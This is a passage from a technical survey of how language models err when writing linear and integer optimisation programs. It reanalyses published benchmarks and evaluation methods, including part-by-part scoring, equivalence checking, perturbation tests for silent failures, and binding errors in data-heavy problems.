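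The choice of variable type can noticeably change the optimum. One MAMO problem asks for the cheapest meal plan that gives a bodybuilder enough protein, carbohydrates and calories from six foods. If portions can be fractions, the best plan uses about 6.4 units of steak and 5.7 of spinach and costs $53.90. If they must be whole, it uses six of steak, five of spinach and one of rice, and costs $57. The paper treats fractions as correct because the problem text does not require whole portions. Someone sorting failures who thinks that people buy food in whole units would label a program that allows fractions as having the wrong variable type.

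Li and colleagues count missing links as variable errors, which also raises the number of variable errors relative to constraint errors. The size of this effect is unknown because nobody has published how many of their 1,126 outputs have a missing link. To close the gap by itself, reclassifying missing links would have to move about 280 outputs from variable errors to constraint errors, even if no output fell into both groups.

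The problems in a study also affect how common each kind of error appears, because a formulation with more constraints offers more chances to get one wrong. Suppose that a language model has an independent 5% chance of an error in each group of variables and each group of constraints. With three groups of variables and four of constraints, 14% of its formulations would have a variable error and 19% a constraint error. With four groups of variables and 12 of constraints, the figures would be 19% and 46%. Constraints would then look much more error-prone, although the language model handles each group equally reliably.

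Li and colleagues used mostly easy problems with few constraints, while most of the failures in *ORThought* and in Zhou and colleagues' study came from harder problems. This could help explain why their rankings differ, but none of the studies reports error rates per variable or per constraint that could confirm it.

The order of error types by frequency also differs between language models on the same problems. In Li and colleagues' data, constraint errors are more common than variable errors for ORLM and SIRL, but variable errors are ten times as common as constraint errors for Qwen3-32b. A firm deciding which errors to look for first would learn more from sorting 50 of its own language model's failed formulations, on its own problems, than from any of the published rankings.

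## Comparing generated models with a reference, part by part

The experts in the preceding studies sorted errors by reading the programs. Software can do some of this work if it has a reference model. It pairs each variable and constraint in the generated program with its counterpart in the reference, then scores each kind separately. A program that passes answer matching can still get a low score for its constraints.

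### Scores for constraints and variables

Refai and Ahmed (2025), in *Peering Inside the Black Box*, define two scores for constraints. Let TP be the number of generated constraints that match one in the reference, FP the number that match none, and FN the number of reference constraints that the generated program lacks. Then

precision = TP / (TP + FP) and recall = TP / (TP + FN).

Invented constraints lower precision, and omitted ones lower recall. The same formulas apply to variables.

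A matched constraint can still contain a wrong number. To measure this, Refai and Ahmed evaluate both versions of the constraint at the same sample plans. If fₖ is the reference version of constraint k and gₖ the generated one, the root mean squared error over m matched constraints and n sample plans is

√( Σₖ Σᵢ (fₖ(xᵢ) − gₖ(xᵢ))² / (mn) ).

Suppose a language model makes three mistakes in the workshop program. It omits the contract, adds a rule that chairs cannot outnumber tables, and writes 3 hours of labour per chair instead of 4. The wood, labour and set-up link constraints can still be matched with their counterparts in the reference, so precision and recall are both 3/4. Consider four sample plans: four chairs with two, three or four tables, and seven tables with no chairs. The two versions of the labour constraint differ by 4, 4, 4 and 0 hours on these plans, and the other matched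 constraints agree. The squared differences add up to 48 across 12 comparisons (three constraints on four plans), so the error is √(48/12) = 2.

This program passes answer matching because the solver returns the correct four tables and four chairs, with a profit of 220. If the workshop had only 20 hours of labour, the best plan would be seven tables and no chairs. The faulty program would still return four of each, which takes 24 hours.

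The size of the error depends on the units. If both programs measured labour in minutes, the error would be 120 instead of 2, although each program would allow the same plans as before.

### Three language models on four problems

Refai and Ahmed tested GPT-5 and two much smaller models, LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct and DeepSeek Math 7B Instruct. The four problems were packing a knapsack, assigning aircraft to routes, choosing the cheapest adequate diet and scheduling aircraft landings. Each language model tried each problem with six prompts:

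- a basic request
- an instruction to act as an expert
- chain-of-thought prompting
- program-of-thought, which asks for reasoning laid out like an algorithm
- self-consistency, which asks for three formulations and a choice of the best
- modular prompting, which asks for the variables, objective and constraints one at a time

The optimality gap is the difference between the program's optimal value and the reference value, divided by the reference value. The table counts each language model's 24 runs. Three LLaMA runs have no published gap, so they do not count as having a gap of zero.

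| Language model | Runs with every reference constraint | Runs with a gap of zero |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19 | 24 |
| DeepSeek Math | 14 | 16 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 16 | 13 |

Chain-of-thought, self-consistency and modular prompting worked best overall. On the landing problem, GPT-5 included every constraint only with the last two.

Refai and Ahmed conclude that solver performance depends mainly on constraint recall and constraint error, and less on constraint precision and the variable scores. The optimality gap correlated with constraint error at 0.92 and with constraint recall at −0.39.

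### How well the scores predict the result

The correlation of 0.92 between constraint error and the gap depends on a single run, in which LLaMA's program for assigning aircraft had a gap of 160 and a constraint error of 37.63. Without that run, the correlation in the published results is only about 0.18. The correlation between recall and the gap becomes slightly stronger, at about −0.48, so the evidence linking recall to the gap is better than the evidence linking constraint error to it.

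Even so, 12 of the 23 runs with missing constraints had a gap of zero. This can happen because an omission changes the optimal value only if it admits a better plan, as the relaxation results show. In the landing problem, the three aircraft have target times of 4, 8 and 14, and no pair needs more than 4 units between landings. All three can therefore land on time, and the separation rules do not affect the optimum. GPT-5 enforced those rules only partly in four of its six attempts and still had a gap of zero each time. If the second aircraft's target were 5 instead of 8, a program without the separation rules would still report no penalty, but its schedule would land two aircraft too close together.

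In the diet problem, DeepSeek sometimes left out the requirement that food quantities be non-negative. Gurobi's default lower bound of zero may have restored it when the researchers solved the program, which would have hidden the omission.

Precision may look unimportant partly because many of the invented constraints were redundant. In the knapsack problem, LLaMA often added a rule that yes/no variables could not be negative, which excludes no plan. An invented constraint that does exclude plans can make the optimum worse, as the restriction results show. In one of DeepSeek's runs on aircraft assignment, which had a precision of 0.5 and a gap of 0.45, invented constraints were the only fault visible in the scores.

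Variables also mattered more than the conclusion suggests. On the landing problem, every run with a variable recall of at least 0.75 had a gap of zero. Among runs with a recall of 0.5 or less, every published gap was positive. Three of the runs with a positive gap had perfect constraint recall. This pattern comes from one problem, and GPT-5 produced most of the successful runs, so the pattern may reflect the general difference between GPT-5 and the smaller models.

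Some of the scores are hard to interpret. The landing problem has an optimal value of zero, so the gap formula would divide by zero, and the sizes of the positive gaps there have no clear meaning. Constraint recalls of 0.66 and 0.75 both appear for that problem, although its reference model lists only five groups of constraints. The number of constraints counted as the full set apparently varied between runs.

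### Writing the dual of a linear program

*DualSchool* asks language models to write the dual of a linear program and compares the structure of their answers. The task has no business description that a model could misread. The dual is a second linear program with one variable for each constraint of the original. If the original has an optimum, the dual has the same optimal value. Here are the two programs for a simplified workshop that has no set-up cost or contract and can make fractions of tables and chairs.

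| Original | Dual |
|---|---|
| maximise 30x + 40y | minimise 21w + 25h |
| 3x + 2y ≤ 21 | 3w + 2h ≥ 30 |
| 2x + 4y ≤ 25 | 2w + 4h ≥ 40 |
| x, y ≥ 0 | w, h ≥ 0 |

Here w and h are the shadow prices of wood and labour. Both programs have an optimal value of 292.5.

The study tested seven open language models on more than 1,300 linear programs, most with two to four variables. Valid duals can follow different conventions, so before comparing a generated dual with a correct one, the study standardises the direction of inequalities and the signs of variables. It also removes slack variables, which turn inequalities into equations by measuring the unused amount. It then represents each program as a graph, with a node for every variable and constraint and a link wherever a variable appears in a constraint, and counts the edits needed to turn one graph into the other.

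The table shows the percentage of Phi 4's duals that passed each test when the prompt contained no worked example. Phi 4 was the most accurate model on most of the problem sets.

| Problem set | Same graph | Same graph after standardising | Same optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt | 24.4 | 47.8 | 53.7 |
| NLP4LP | 10.5 | 30.8 | 46.8 |
| ComplexOR | 7.1 | 35.7 | 50.0 |
| MAMO, easy set | 8.1 | 7.9 | 24.8 |

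On NLP4LP, about a third of the duals with the right value failed the structural test. In an informal review, the most common reason was a missing variable bound that happened to be redundant. In the workshop's dual, for example, omitting w ≥ 0 leaves the value at 292.5, because w is 5 at the optimum. If the workshop had 100 units of wood, the correct value would be 375, but the dual without w ≥ 0 would be unbounded.

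A language model can also pass the value test by copying the original program, since a program and its dual have the same optimal value. But some answers that fail the structural test may be correct duals, because the standardising step does not account for rescaled constraints or substituted variables.

The review lists three common mistakes in duals that were almost right. One was the unintended default bound of zero described earlier. Another was reversing the bounds on all variables without changing the coefficients to match. In the workshop's dual, this mistake would require w and h to be zero or less and so make the program infeasible.

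The third mistake was omitting the dual variable for an upper limit when the original variable also had a lower limit. If the workshop could make at most four chairs, the dual would need a third variable for that limit. Without it, the program gives 292.5 instead of 290, as if the workshop had no limit on chairs.

Language models also had trouble identifying errors the researchers had planted. The best models recognised a reversed objective sense in 70–90% of cases, but most models scored close to or below chance on subtler errors. All seven models tested were small or medium-sized and available by early 2025, so these rates do not describe current leading models.

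### Correct programs with low scores

The main objection to part-by-part scoring is that a correct program can have different parts from the reference. Suppose a language model writes the workshop's labour constraint as 2x + 4y + s = 25, with a slack variable s ≥ 0, and adds the redundant constraint y ≤ 10. The program is still correct, but if the software matches only constraints with the same form, precision is 3/5 and recall is 3/4. The faulty program with three mistakes had higher precision and the same recall, scoring 3/4 on both.

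Standardising can remove the slack variable, but every other kind of rewriting needs its own rule. The Weisfeiler-Lehman test compares two graphs by repeatedly relabelling each node according to its neighbours' labels, then checking whether the two sets of labels match. Zhai and colleagues tried it on six kinds of equivalent rewriting, including slack variables, substitutions and redundant constraints, and it rejected every rewritten program as different from the original.

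Wang and colleagues use a version of this test in *ORGEval*. They report that it gives consistent results across different data and is much faster than solving the programs, especially when they are hard to solve.

Graph comparison also rejects some programs by recent language models whose feasible sets are correct. Zhu and Xu (2026), in *ModelEquivBench*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on 173 problems, each with two wordings. They proved that 233 of the generated programs had exactly the same feasible set as the reference once the variables were aligned. Their own implementation of an *ORGEval*-style comparison rejected 51 of these (22%). Some of the 51 may still have been incorrect because of a wrong objective.

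### Checking a solution instead of the parts

*EquivaMap* (Zhai and colleagues) checks whether the plan returned by the generated program is feasible and optimal in the reference model, so it doesn't need to match constraints. To translate the plan, GPT-4 reads a description of the variables in both programs and proposes a linear formula for each reference variable in terms of the generated ones. The method makes three attempts and accepts the program if any succeeds.

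The formulas for the rewritten workshop program keep x, y and z and drop s. The translated plan is four tables and four chairs with the chair line set up, so the program passes.

The underlying definition requires a mapping f, computable in reasonable time, such that

if x* is optimal for the generated program, then f(x*) is optimal for the reference.

The requirement applies in only one direction, so the generated program may exclude some of the reference model's optimal plans. Zhai and colleagues allow this because modellers often add constraints to remove duplicate solutions, such as those that arise when machines are identical.

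In the researchers' tests, *EquivaMap* classified every pair correctly. Answer matching rejected every rescaled program and accepted every pair of unrelated problems in which the researchers had replaced both objectives with zero.

### What one optimal plan can hide

*EquivaMap* would accept the workshop program with three mistakes, because the program's optimal plan is also feasible and optimal in the reference model. It checks only the returned plan on one set of data, so it can miss any error that leaves that plan optimal.

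*SOVER* (Bhattacharyya and Baranwal, 2026) gives a similar example of a workshop that can make desks and bookshelves. The best plan is to make only desks, so leaving out the limit on bookshelf sales does not change it.

The perfect score in Zhai and colleagues' tests does not address this weakness. They deleted constraints from 173 programs, choosing ones that were binding at the optimum. Answer matching also detected all 173 deletions, so each must have changed the optimal value.

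Ties between optimal plans can also hide errors. The definition covers every optimal plan of the generated program, but the method checks only the one the solver returns. In the earlier example of the missing contract, three plans tie when a chair earns 60, and one of them breaks the contract. Whether *EquivaMap* accepts the program depends on which of the three the solver returns.

A wrong mapping can cause the opposite mistake and reject a correct program. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal reran *EquivaMap* with several newer language models, and it classified 88.8% of 2,178 pairs correctly. It recognised only 186 of 243 programs with substituted variables and 166 of 243 with rescaled objectives as equivalent. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal attribute the errors mainly to inaccurate or incomplete mappings.

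### Comparing every plan

*SOVER* covers every plan, using the same kind of equivalence test as Zhang and colleagues. A language model proposes how the variables correspond, and a logic solver then searches for a counterexample. For the workshop program with three mistakes, the solver could find the plan with two tables and five chairs, which the reference allows but the invented rule forbids. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal report correct results for 2,173 of the 2,178 pairs, including 241 of the 243 programs with deleted constraints.

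This stricter test also rejects programs written to exclude duplicate solutions, which *EquivaMap* can accept. The test still needs a correct mapping, and its logical search can become very slow for programs with thousands of variables and constraints.

Zhu and Xu align the variables using fixed rules instead of a language model. They report separately whether the feasible sets, the ranking of plans, the optimal values and the optimal plans agree. When the feasible sets differ, their system can show whether the generated program is a relaxation, a restriction or neither. Three language models produced 686 programs that the system could read, and it proved at least one difference from the reference in 109 of them.

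Answer matching accepted none of the programs that the system proved wrong. This is weak evidence that answer matching is safe, because the system could align the variables in only 571 of the 686 programs and determine whether the feasible sets were equal in only 246 of those 571.

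## Experiments on errors that raise no alarm

Comparing a program with a reference model can expose an error that the solver does not report, but a firm with a new problem has no reference model. In *ReLoop* (February 2026), Lian and colleagues measured how often language models write incorrect programs that still return a feasible solution. They then tested whether changing a number in the problem reveals the mistake without a reference model. Other studies traced such errors to their causes in routing and packing problems and in problems with large tables of data. None of this work covers language models released since September 2026, so the error rates may not describe the newest ones.

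### The retail inventory problems

The main test in *ReLoop* has 190 problems in which a retailer decides how much of each product to order and when. The basic version has three perishable products, five distribution centres and 20 weeks of demand. Lian and colleagues created 38 variations on it, for example by shrinking the cold stores or adding a minimum order. Each variation appears five times, once with the original figures and four times with demand and storage changed by up to 15%. An answer counts as right if its optimal value is within 0.01% of the reference value, or within 1% in the group of problems with minimum orders and pack sizes.

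The full method starts with a structured prompt that tells the language model to interpret the problem, write the mathematics and the code, and check the code against the description. If the code crashes or the program is infeasible or unbounded, the language model gets up to three more attempts. The test that changes numbers comes last. The table gives the published percentages as numbers of problems.

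| Language model and method | Feasible solution | Right value | Feasible but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, simple prompt | 173 | 1 | 172 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, structured prompt | 101 | 7 | 94 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, full method | 185 | 11 | 174 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, simple prompt | 137 | 43 | 94 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, structured prompt | 178 | 59 | 119 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, full method | 190 | 59 | 131 |

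The extreme result mentioned earlier, 91.1% feasible and 0.5% correct, came from DeepSeek-V3.2 with a simple prompt. With the full method, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 72.1% to 100% feasible and from 22.6% to 31.1% correct. Three smaller models, each with 32 billion parameters, solved no problems correctly under any method.

The full method also increased Claude's silent failures. It eliminated all 53 cases without a feasible solution but added only 16 right answers, so the number of feasible but wrong programs rose from 94 to 131. A user would have nothing to distinguish these wrong answers from the right ones.

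Claude's right answers were concentrated in a few kinds of problem. With the full method, it solved 19 of the 20 problems about basic operations. It solved none of the 20 about scarce storage or supply, none of the 20 with extreme demand or storage limits, and none of the 20 about lead times, minimum orders and pack sizes. The five versions of a variation share a structure, so misunderstanding one rule can make all five answers wrong.

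Some of these zeros may be due to the benchmark. The example prompt in the paper includes an equation that sends each distribution centre a fixed share of every delivery, equal to its share of demand. The published reference formulation instead has a separate order for each centre, so the retailer can choose the split. Suppose two centres each have half the demand, but one has room for 100 units and the other for 10. The equation limits a delivery to 20 units, while the reference formulation allows 110. If the other prompts contain the same equation and the reference values come from the published formulation, a program that follows its prompt could fail whenever storage is tight.

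### Traps in perishable stock

The reference formulation tracks goods by how long they have left. If I(t, k) is the stock at the start of week t with k weeks left, and y(t, k) is the amount of it sold that week, then

I(t + 1, k) = I(t, k + 1) − y(t, k + 1).

New goods enter with their full shelf life, and anything unsold in its last week expires. Lian and colleagues describe several mistakes in this accounting that leave the program feasible.

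One error that raises no alarm is phantom opening stock. The formulation has to state that the shop has no older goods in the first week, or the solver can add any amount of them at no cost. Suppose a juice bar sells 5 bottles a week for three weeks. A bottle costs 10, keeps for four weeks and costs 1 for each week in storage. The best plan buys 5 bottles every week and costs 150. Without the opening condition, the solver starts with 15 older bottles, buys none and reports a cost of 15, all for storage.

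According to Lian and colleagues, this error drives the cost to about zero, but that requires the phantom goods to last until the end of the plan. In the basic retail problem, the longest shelf life is 10 weeks, so older opening stock can cover at most the first nine of the 20 weeks. The reported cost would be far too low, but a manager might not find it absurd.

Reversed ageing can make a program either too strict or too loose. Suppose the juice keeps for only two weeks, and its price is 10 in the first week and 20 afterwards. The best plan is to buy 10 bottles in the first week and 5 in the third, at a cost of 205. If the reversed index makes new juice expire after one week, the solver returns a plan to buy 5 bottles every week, and the cost rises to 250. If the index prevents juice from expiring, the solver returns a plan to buy all 15 bottles in the first week at a reported cost of 165,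 but the last 5 are out of date when the bar needs them.

Leading models reversed the substitution about 35% of the time, which can leave customers unserved. If the shop is 4 basic units short and has 4 premium units to spare, the correct program uses the premium units and serves everyone. The reversed program leaves 4 customers unserved, at a cost of 50 each in the basic retail problem.

The double counting described earlier, which charges expired goods for both storage and waste, has a smaller effect. The optimal value is still right if nothing expires. Otherwise, the plan may stay the same but have a reported cost that is slightly too high.

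Lian and colleagues say they left constraint equations out of the prompts, but the example prompt in the paper contains equations for ageing, waste, holding cost and substitution, with an instruction to implement them exactly. If the other prompts are similar, a language model that made one of these mistakes had been given the right equation. The benchmark would then partly measure how well language models combine given equations into a program, rather than whether they can work them out from a business description.

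Some mistakes with the same data are easier to catch. Language models often write programs that read each week's demand from the next week's list entry, because Python numbers list entries from zero. These programs crash at the last week, when they try to read an entry that does not exist.

### Changing a number to find a missing constraint

The *ReLoop* test for missing constraints, mentioned earlier, relies on the fact that changing a capacity cannot affect the optimal value of a program that ignores it. A language model lists up to ten constraints that the description requires, along with the number that governs each one. The system multiplies a capacity by 0.001, a demand by 100 or any other number by 0.01, and solves the program again. If the optimal value was z* before the change and is z′ after it, the relative change is

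r = |z′ − z*| / |z*|.

When r is below 5%, the system warns that the constraint is probably missing and asks the language model for a repair. It records a change between 5% and 30% but takes no action. The system treats a larger change or an infeasible status as evidence that the constraint is present.

The table shows the test applied to several versions of the workshop program. In the fourth row, the 20 in the set-up link is the maximum number of chairs the chair line can make, as given in the description.

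| Workshop program | Number changed | Optimal value | Result of the test | Correct result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Labour limit, 25 to 0.025 | 220, then infeasible | Constraint present | Yes |
| Labour omitted | Labour limit, 25 to 0.025 | 280, then 280 | Warning | Yes |
| Contract omitted | Contract, 2 to 200 tables | 220, then 220 | Warning | Yes |
| Correct, with a line capacity of 20 | Line capacity, 20 to 0.02 | 220, then 210 | Warning | No, false alarm |
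| Contract reversed, x ≤ 2 | Contract, 2 to 200 tables | 200, then 220 | Recorded, no repair | No, missed |
| Labour per chair written as 3 | Labour limit, 25 to 0.025 | 280, then infeasible | Constraint present | No, missed |

The omitted contract shows the strength of the method. Answer matching would accept that program, but multiplying the contract by 100 exposes the omission.

The false alarm occurs because the workshop has a good alternative to making chairs. With almost no line capacity, it makes seven tables and earns 210, only 4.5% less than before. The constraint works correctly, but the change is below the 5% threshold.

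The program with the wrong labour coefficient recommends two tables and seven chairs, which would take 32 hours of labour when only 25 are available. The test misses this error because it checks only whether labour limits production, and the faulty constraint still does. The test also misses invented constraints, such as a minimum of twice as many tables as chairs, because it covers only constraints that the language model found in the description.

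Even a correct warning may not lead to a repair. To avoid making programs worse, *ReLoop* discards any repair that changes the optimal value by more than 4%. Adding the missing labour constraint to the workshop program lowers the optimal value by 21%, from 280 to 220, so *ReLoop* would restore the faulty version. It would keep a repair that adds the missing contract, because that leaves the value at 220. The safeguard therefore blocks many of the repairs that matter most for the current data.

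The test also has to change the right number. Li and Hai object that *ReLoop* relies on a language model to identify which number in the code is the capacity. In the workshop example, the number of tables in the contract, the hours of labour per table and the units of wood per chair are all 2. Suppose the program omits the contract and the system changes the labour per table by mistake. The solver then returns a plan with six chairs and no tables. The profit falls by 18%, from 220 to 180, so the system issues no warning about the missing contract.

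*ReLoop* reduces this risk by asking the language model to put the numbers in a named list that the code reads. If that fails, *ReLoop* searches the code for a similar name and changes the number there. The same language model writes the program and lists the constraints to test, so it may omit the same constraint from both. Lian and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### Where the test improved accuracy

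Lian and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time, so the effect of the perturbation test can be seen separately. The test helped most on the 203 complex linear programs they used from MAMO.

| Method | Claude, MAMO | DeepSeek, MAMO | Claude, retail | DeepSeek, retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 70.4% | 60.1% | 22.6% | 0.5% |
| Structured prompt | 73.9% | 59.6% | 31.1% | 3.7% |
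| With new attempts after visible failures | 75.4% | 60.6% | 31.1% | 5.8% |
| With the perturbation test | 79.8% | 62.6% | 31.1% | 5.8% |

The test and the repairs that followed raised Claude's accuracy on MAMO by 4.4 points, correcting 11 answers and spoiling two. If a repair were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. The repairs corrected four of DeepSeek's answers and spoiled none, which is weaker evidence of improvement. The test did not improve either model's strict accuracy on the retail problems.

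Lian and colleagues attribute the difference to the kinds of error in each benchmark. MAMO has short descriptions with separate constraints, so a faulty program typically lacks a single constraint or cost. In the retail problems, language models often organise the whole problem incorrectly. Such a program can include every capacity and still give plausible results when one changes. The 4% limit on repairs may also explain the difference, since correcting a badly organised program would usually change the optimal value by more than that.

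Scores under a looser tolerance give some support to their account. When answers within 1% of the reference value count as correct, the full method's score on the retail problems rises from 11 to 21 for DeepSeek but only from 59 to 67 for Claude. DeepSeek's extra answers may come from nearly correct programs with a wrong number in them, while most of Claude's failures are further from the reference value.

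The results for IndustryOR are harder to interpret. Claude's accuracy was 66% with a simple prompt and 68% with the full method. DeepSeek's was 50% and 62%, but the 50% comes from an earlier study by another group, so differences between the two experiments may explain part of its gain.

Lian and colleagues also report how far the IndustryOR values were from the reference. By their count, 34% were within 1%, which they interpret as subtle coefficient errors, and 47% were more than 10% away. The paper does not name the language model behind these figures. It says they cover "all non-crashed instances", which should include right answers, whose deviation is zero. But four of the five models got at least 40% of the problems right under every method, so more than 34% of their values must have been within 1%. The figures would make more sense if they covered only wrong answers. The remaining 19%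 would then be wrong answers between 1% and 10% away, which is more than the "almost no instances" that Lian and colleagues consider correctable.

The method can also lower a model's score. OptMATH, a model specially trained to write optimisation programs, fell from 56.2% to 31.0% on MAMO with the full method. The structured prompt, which did not suit the format OptMATH had learned, lowered its score to 30.0%, and the rest of the method recovered only one point.

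### Silent failures in combinatorial programs

*Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined the causes of silent failure further. Its benchmark has 100 combinatorial problems, which ask for a valid arrangement of separate items, such as a route, a timetable or a packing plan. Three language models wrote one program per problem, and each program had to work on many sets of data. The comparison covers the 2,565 sets for which a reference program finished within 256 seconds.

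The language models wrote each program in three ways. In plain Python, they had to design the search for a solution themselves. The other two ways left the search to CP-SAT, a solver from Google. The models described the problem in Python for one and in MiniZinc, a language designed for stating constraints, for the other.

| Approach | Measure | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
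| Plain Python | Right answers | 63.4% | 60.6% | 29.1% |
| | Wrong among returned answers | 18.8% | 14.4% | 39.1% |
| CP-SAT from Python | Right answers | 70.2% | 71.6% | 43.9% |
| | Wrong among returned answers | 10.7% | 12.2% | 16.1% |
| CP-SAT from MiniZinc | Right answers | 52.2% | 54.4% | 30.0% |
| | Wrong among returned answers | 7.6% | 7.5% | 11.2% |

The answers MiniZinc returned were wrong least often, partly because it rejects badly formed programs before the solver starts. But it returned far fewer answers, so CP-SAT from Python got the most problems right.

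Wang and colleagues read the programs that produced most of the rejected CP-SAT solutions and found four causes of rejection. A fifth cause appeared only in programs written in plain Python.

| Cause | Example | Share of the CP-SAT cases |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar template | A buyer may skip some cities, but the program requires a tour of all of them | 16% |
| Dropped rule | A program includes most of the rules in a long description but not all | 38% |
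| Output in a different form | Unmatched patients in a kidney exchange appear as their own partners, which the checker rejects | 36% |
| Misread marker | A fuel use of zero means a free move, but the program treats it as no route | 10% |
| Faulty search | A Python program runs out of steps and returns every square stacked in the same corner | Plain Python only |

The shares describe about 750 rejected solutions to 12 problems, but these came from only 24 programs, because one mistake can spoil the answers for dozens of data sets. Nine programs gave output in a different form, eight dropped a rule, three misread a marker and one used the wrong template. The other three were for the buyer's problem, where Wang and colleagues attribute the errors to both a template and a dropped rule. If those three are split evenly between the two causes, as in the published shares, dropped rules are only just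 ahead of output mismatches, at 9.5 programs to nine.

The output mismatches may not be modelling errors. In the kidney exchange problem, all three language models listed unmatched patients in the same reasonable way, which the description did not rule out. A hospital could probably use such a plan. Without these cases, the rate of real silent errors would be lower.

Faulty search caused about half of DeepSeek's wrong answers in plain Python, 63% of GPT-5.3-Codex's and 29% of Gemini's. One DeepSeek program had the comment "hope for the best" beside its fallback route. Using a solver for the search removes this cause of error but not the other four.

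### Programs that are too strict or too loose

Wang and colleagues attribute workable but suboptimal plans to programs that are too strict, and unworkable plans to programs that are too loose. Using CP-SAT from Python, the three language models returned 939 wrong solutions. Of these, the reference program rejected 837 as unworkable, while 87 were workable but suboptimal and 15 failed in other ways.

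These figures do not show that loose programs are almost ten times as common as strict ones. Fifty-eight of the 100 problems have no objective, so any workable plan is right, and a strict program passes if it still has a solution. If it has none, the study counts the answer as missing, not wrong. The 87 can also include programs with the right constraints and a wrong objective.

The examples do not always fit this account either. Wang and colleagues use two mistakes to explain plans that the reference program rejected as unworkable. One is requiring a buyer to visit every city, and the other is treating free moves as forbidden. Both should make a program too strict, so its plans should still be workable, although the buyer's tour should be longer. A missing link between purchases and visits, which they also mention, better explains the buyer's unworkable plans.

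CP-SAT also differs from a linear or mixed-integer solver in ways that affect which errors are visible. Its variables take only whole numbers, so a language model cannot forget to require them. It accepts logical rules directly, such as "if the chair line is off, make no chairs", which reduces the need for big-M constraints.

CP-SAT requires a lower and an upper bound for every variable when the code creates it, so a missing constraint does not produce an unbounded status. If the workshop program allowed up to 1,000 tables and omitted both the wood and the labour constraints, CP-SAT would stop production at 1,000 tables, and a user would have to recognise that the plan is absurd. A linear or integer solver with the same bound would also stop at 1,000 tables, but without it the integer solver would report that the program was unbounded.

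Bounds also create a risk when a language model tries to speed up the search. Wang and colleagues also ran the experiment with a prompt that asked for efficiency. DeepSeek's share of right answers with CP-SAT from Python fell from 43.9% to 36.5%, while the two stronger models improved by less than a percentage point. In one problem, GPT-5.3-Codex added a plausible upper bound that excluded the best plan for some data, and accuracy on that problem fell from 100% to 43%. Similarly, a limit of three chairs in the workshop problem would make the solver finish sooner, but it would return five tables and three chairs, with a profit of 210 instead of 220.

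### Long problems and misplaced numbers

A language model that can formulate a type of problem correctly can still fail when the problem contains a lot of data. *OR-LLM-Bench*, by Gao, Ge and colleagues, found that leading models abruptly stop keeping variables and constraints consistent with each other beyond a certain text length, well below the maximum the models accept. On one task, GPT-5 nano's performance dropped by more than 50% beyond about 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words).

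The same researchers, Gao, Ge and colleagues, examined the cause in a second study, *Models Can Model, But Can't Bind* (2026). They distinguished choosing a program's structure from binding, which is attaching each number to the right place in that structure. They kept the formulation the same and enlarged the data tables. The table shows the percentage of right answers among 50 small and 50 large versions of each problem.

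| Problem | Average length in tokens | GPT-5 | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 1,400, then 23,000 | 100, then 90 | 100, then 32 |
| Transport with cost and emissions | 3,600, then 35,000 | 70, then 48 | 60, then 0 |
| Staffing with queues | 5,400, then 34,000 | 80, then 66 | 56, then 0 |

The transport results are the clearest. Both language models solved every small version, so they could formulate the problem, and only the amount of data changed between versions. The staffing problems are nonlinear, so their percentages do not apply to linear and integer programs.

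Small risks add up over many numbers. If a language model places each number correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all k numbers right with probability

pᵏ.

If a language model gets each number right independently with probability 99.9%, it gets all of them right 99% of the time for ten numbers, 90% for 100 and only 37% for 1,000. The workshop description has ten numbers, while a transport problem with 25 depots and 25 shops has 625 delivery costs alone.

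The layout of the data matters as well as the length. GPT-5 nano solved all the small transport problems, which had up to 625 variables and presented their data in tables. It solved only 49.2% of a set of resource problems with at most 20 variables, where every number appeared within a sentence. Some of those sentences also stated whether a product came in whole batches, so the language model had to interpret them as well as copy numbers from them.

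Most failures on these resource problems were silent. For the more capable language models, between 60.4% and 92.3% of the faulty programs had the right number of variables and constraints but the wrong optimal value. Gao and colleagues classify these failures as binding errors, but some may be other mistakes, such as a reversed inequality or a missing whole-number requirement, which also leave both counts unchanged.

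Their tests probably miss some binding errors as well. They judge a program by whether its answer matches the correct one, and argue that a wrong program is very unlikely to return the right value when the numbers are random. That is doubtful for transport problems. With 25 depots and 25 shops, an optimal plan needs at most 49 of the 625 routes. A wrong cost on an unused route leaves the optimal value unchanged unless the error makes that route cheap enough to use.

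Gao and colleagues removed many of the errors by putting the data in a separate file, which the language models wrote code to read instead of copying the numbers from the prompt. In the problems where binding was the main difficulty, first-attempt accuracy rose by 12 to 27 points. The researchers supplied a correct file, as a firm with its data in a database often could. A firm with only a written description would first have to extract the numbers, which is where the errors occur.

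The file helped less with vehicle routing and other problems whose structure was hard to get right. The retail problems in *ReLoop* seem to be of this kind for Claude Opus 4.6, which failed on more than two-thirds of them. Copying errors alone are unlikely to explain these failures, because Claude solved 98% of the small transport problems, some of which had prompts longer than the retail average of about 2,900 tokens.

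## Error records from training systems, students and practice

Some systems for writing linear and integer programs store a lesson after a failed attempt, and the language model reads the relevant lessons before it starts a similar problem. These lessons describe errors in more detail than most hand-sorted samples do, but their purpose is to raise accuracy, not to measure how often each error occurs.

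### AlphaOPT's library of lessons

AlphaOPT, a system Kong and colleagues published in October 2025, had GPT-4o attempt several hundred training problems three times each. If an attempt returned the wrong optimal value, the system compared the program with a correct one. If only the correct value was available, the system rewrote the program until the value matched and treated that version as correct. It then wrote a lesson describing the situation, the mistake and the remedy. The system added a lesson to its library only if the lesson fixed the original failure, and it merged similar lessons.

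The library has three groups of lessons, with 14 broad labels and 38 narrow ones.

| Group | Share of lessons | Largest broad labels (share of the group) |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling particular kinds of problem | 52% | Resource allocation (38.9%), network flow (31.9%), production planning (12.5%) |
| General formulation | 30% | Defining variables (66.7%), writing constraints (16.7%), units and scaling (11.9%) |
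| Code | 18% | Solver syntax (76.0%), reading and checking data (24.0%) |

These percentages fit a library of 139 lessons, split into groups of 72, 42 and 25. A label with an 11.9% share of the 42-lesson group would then contain only five lessons.

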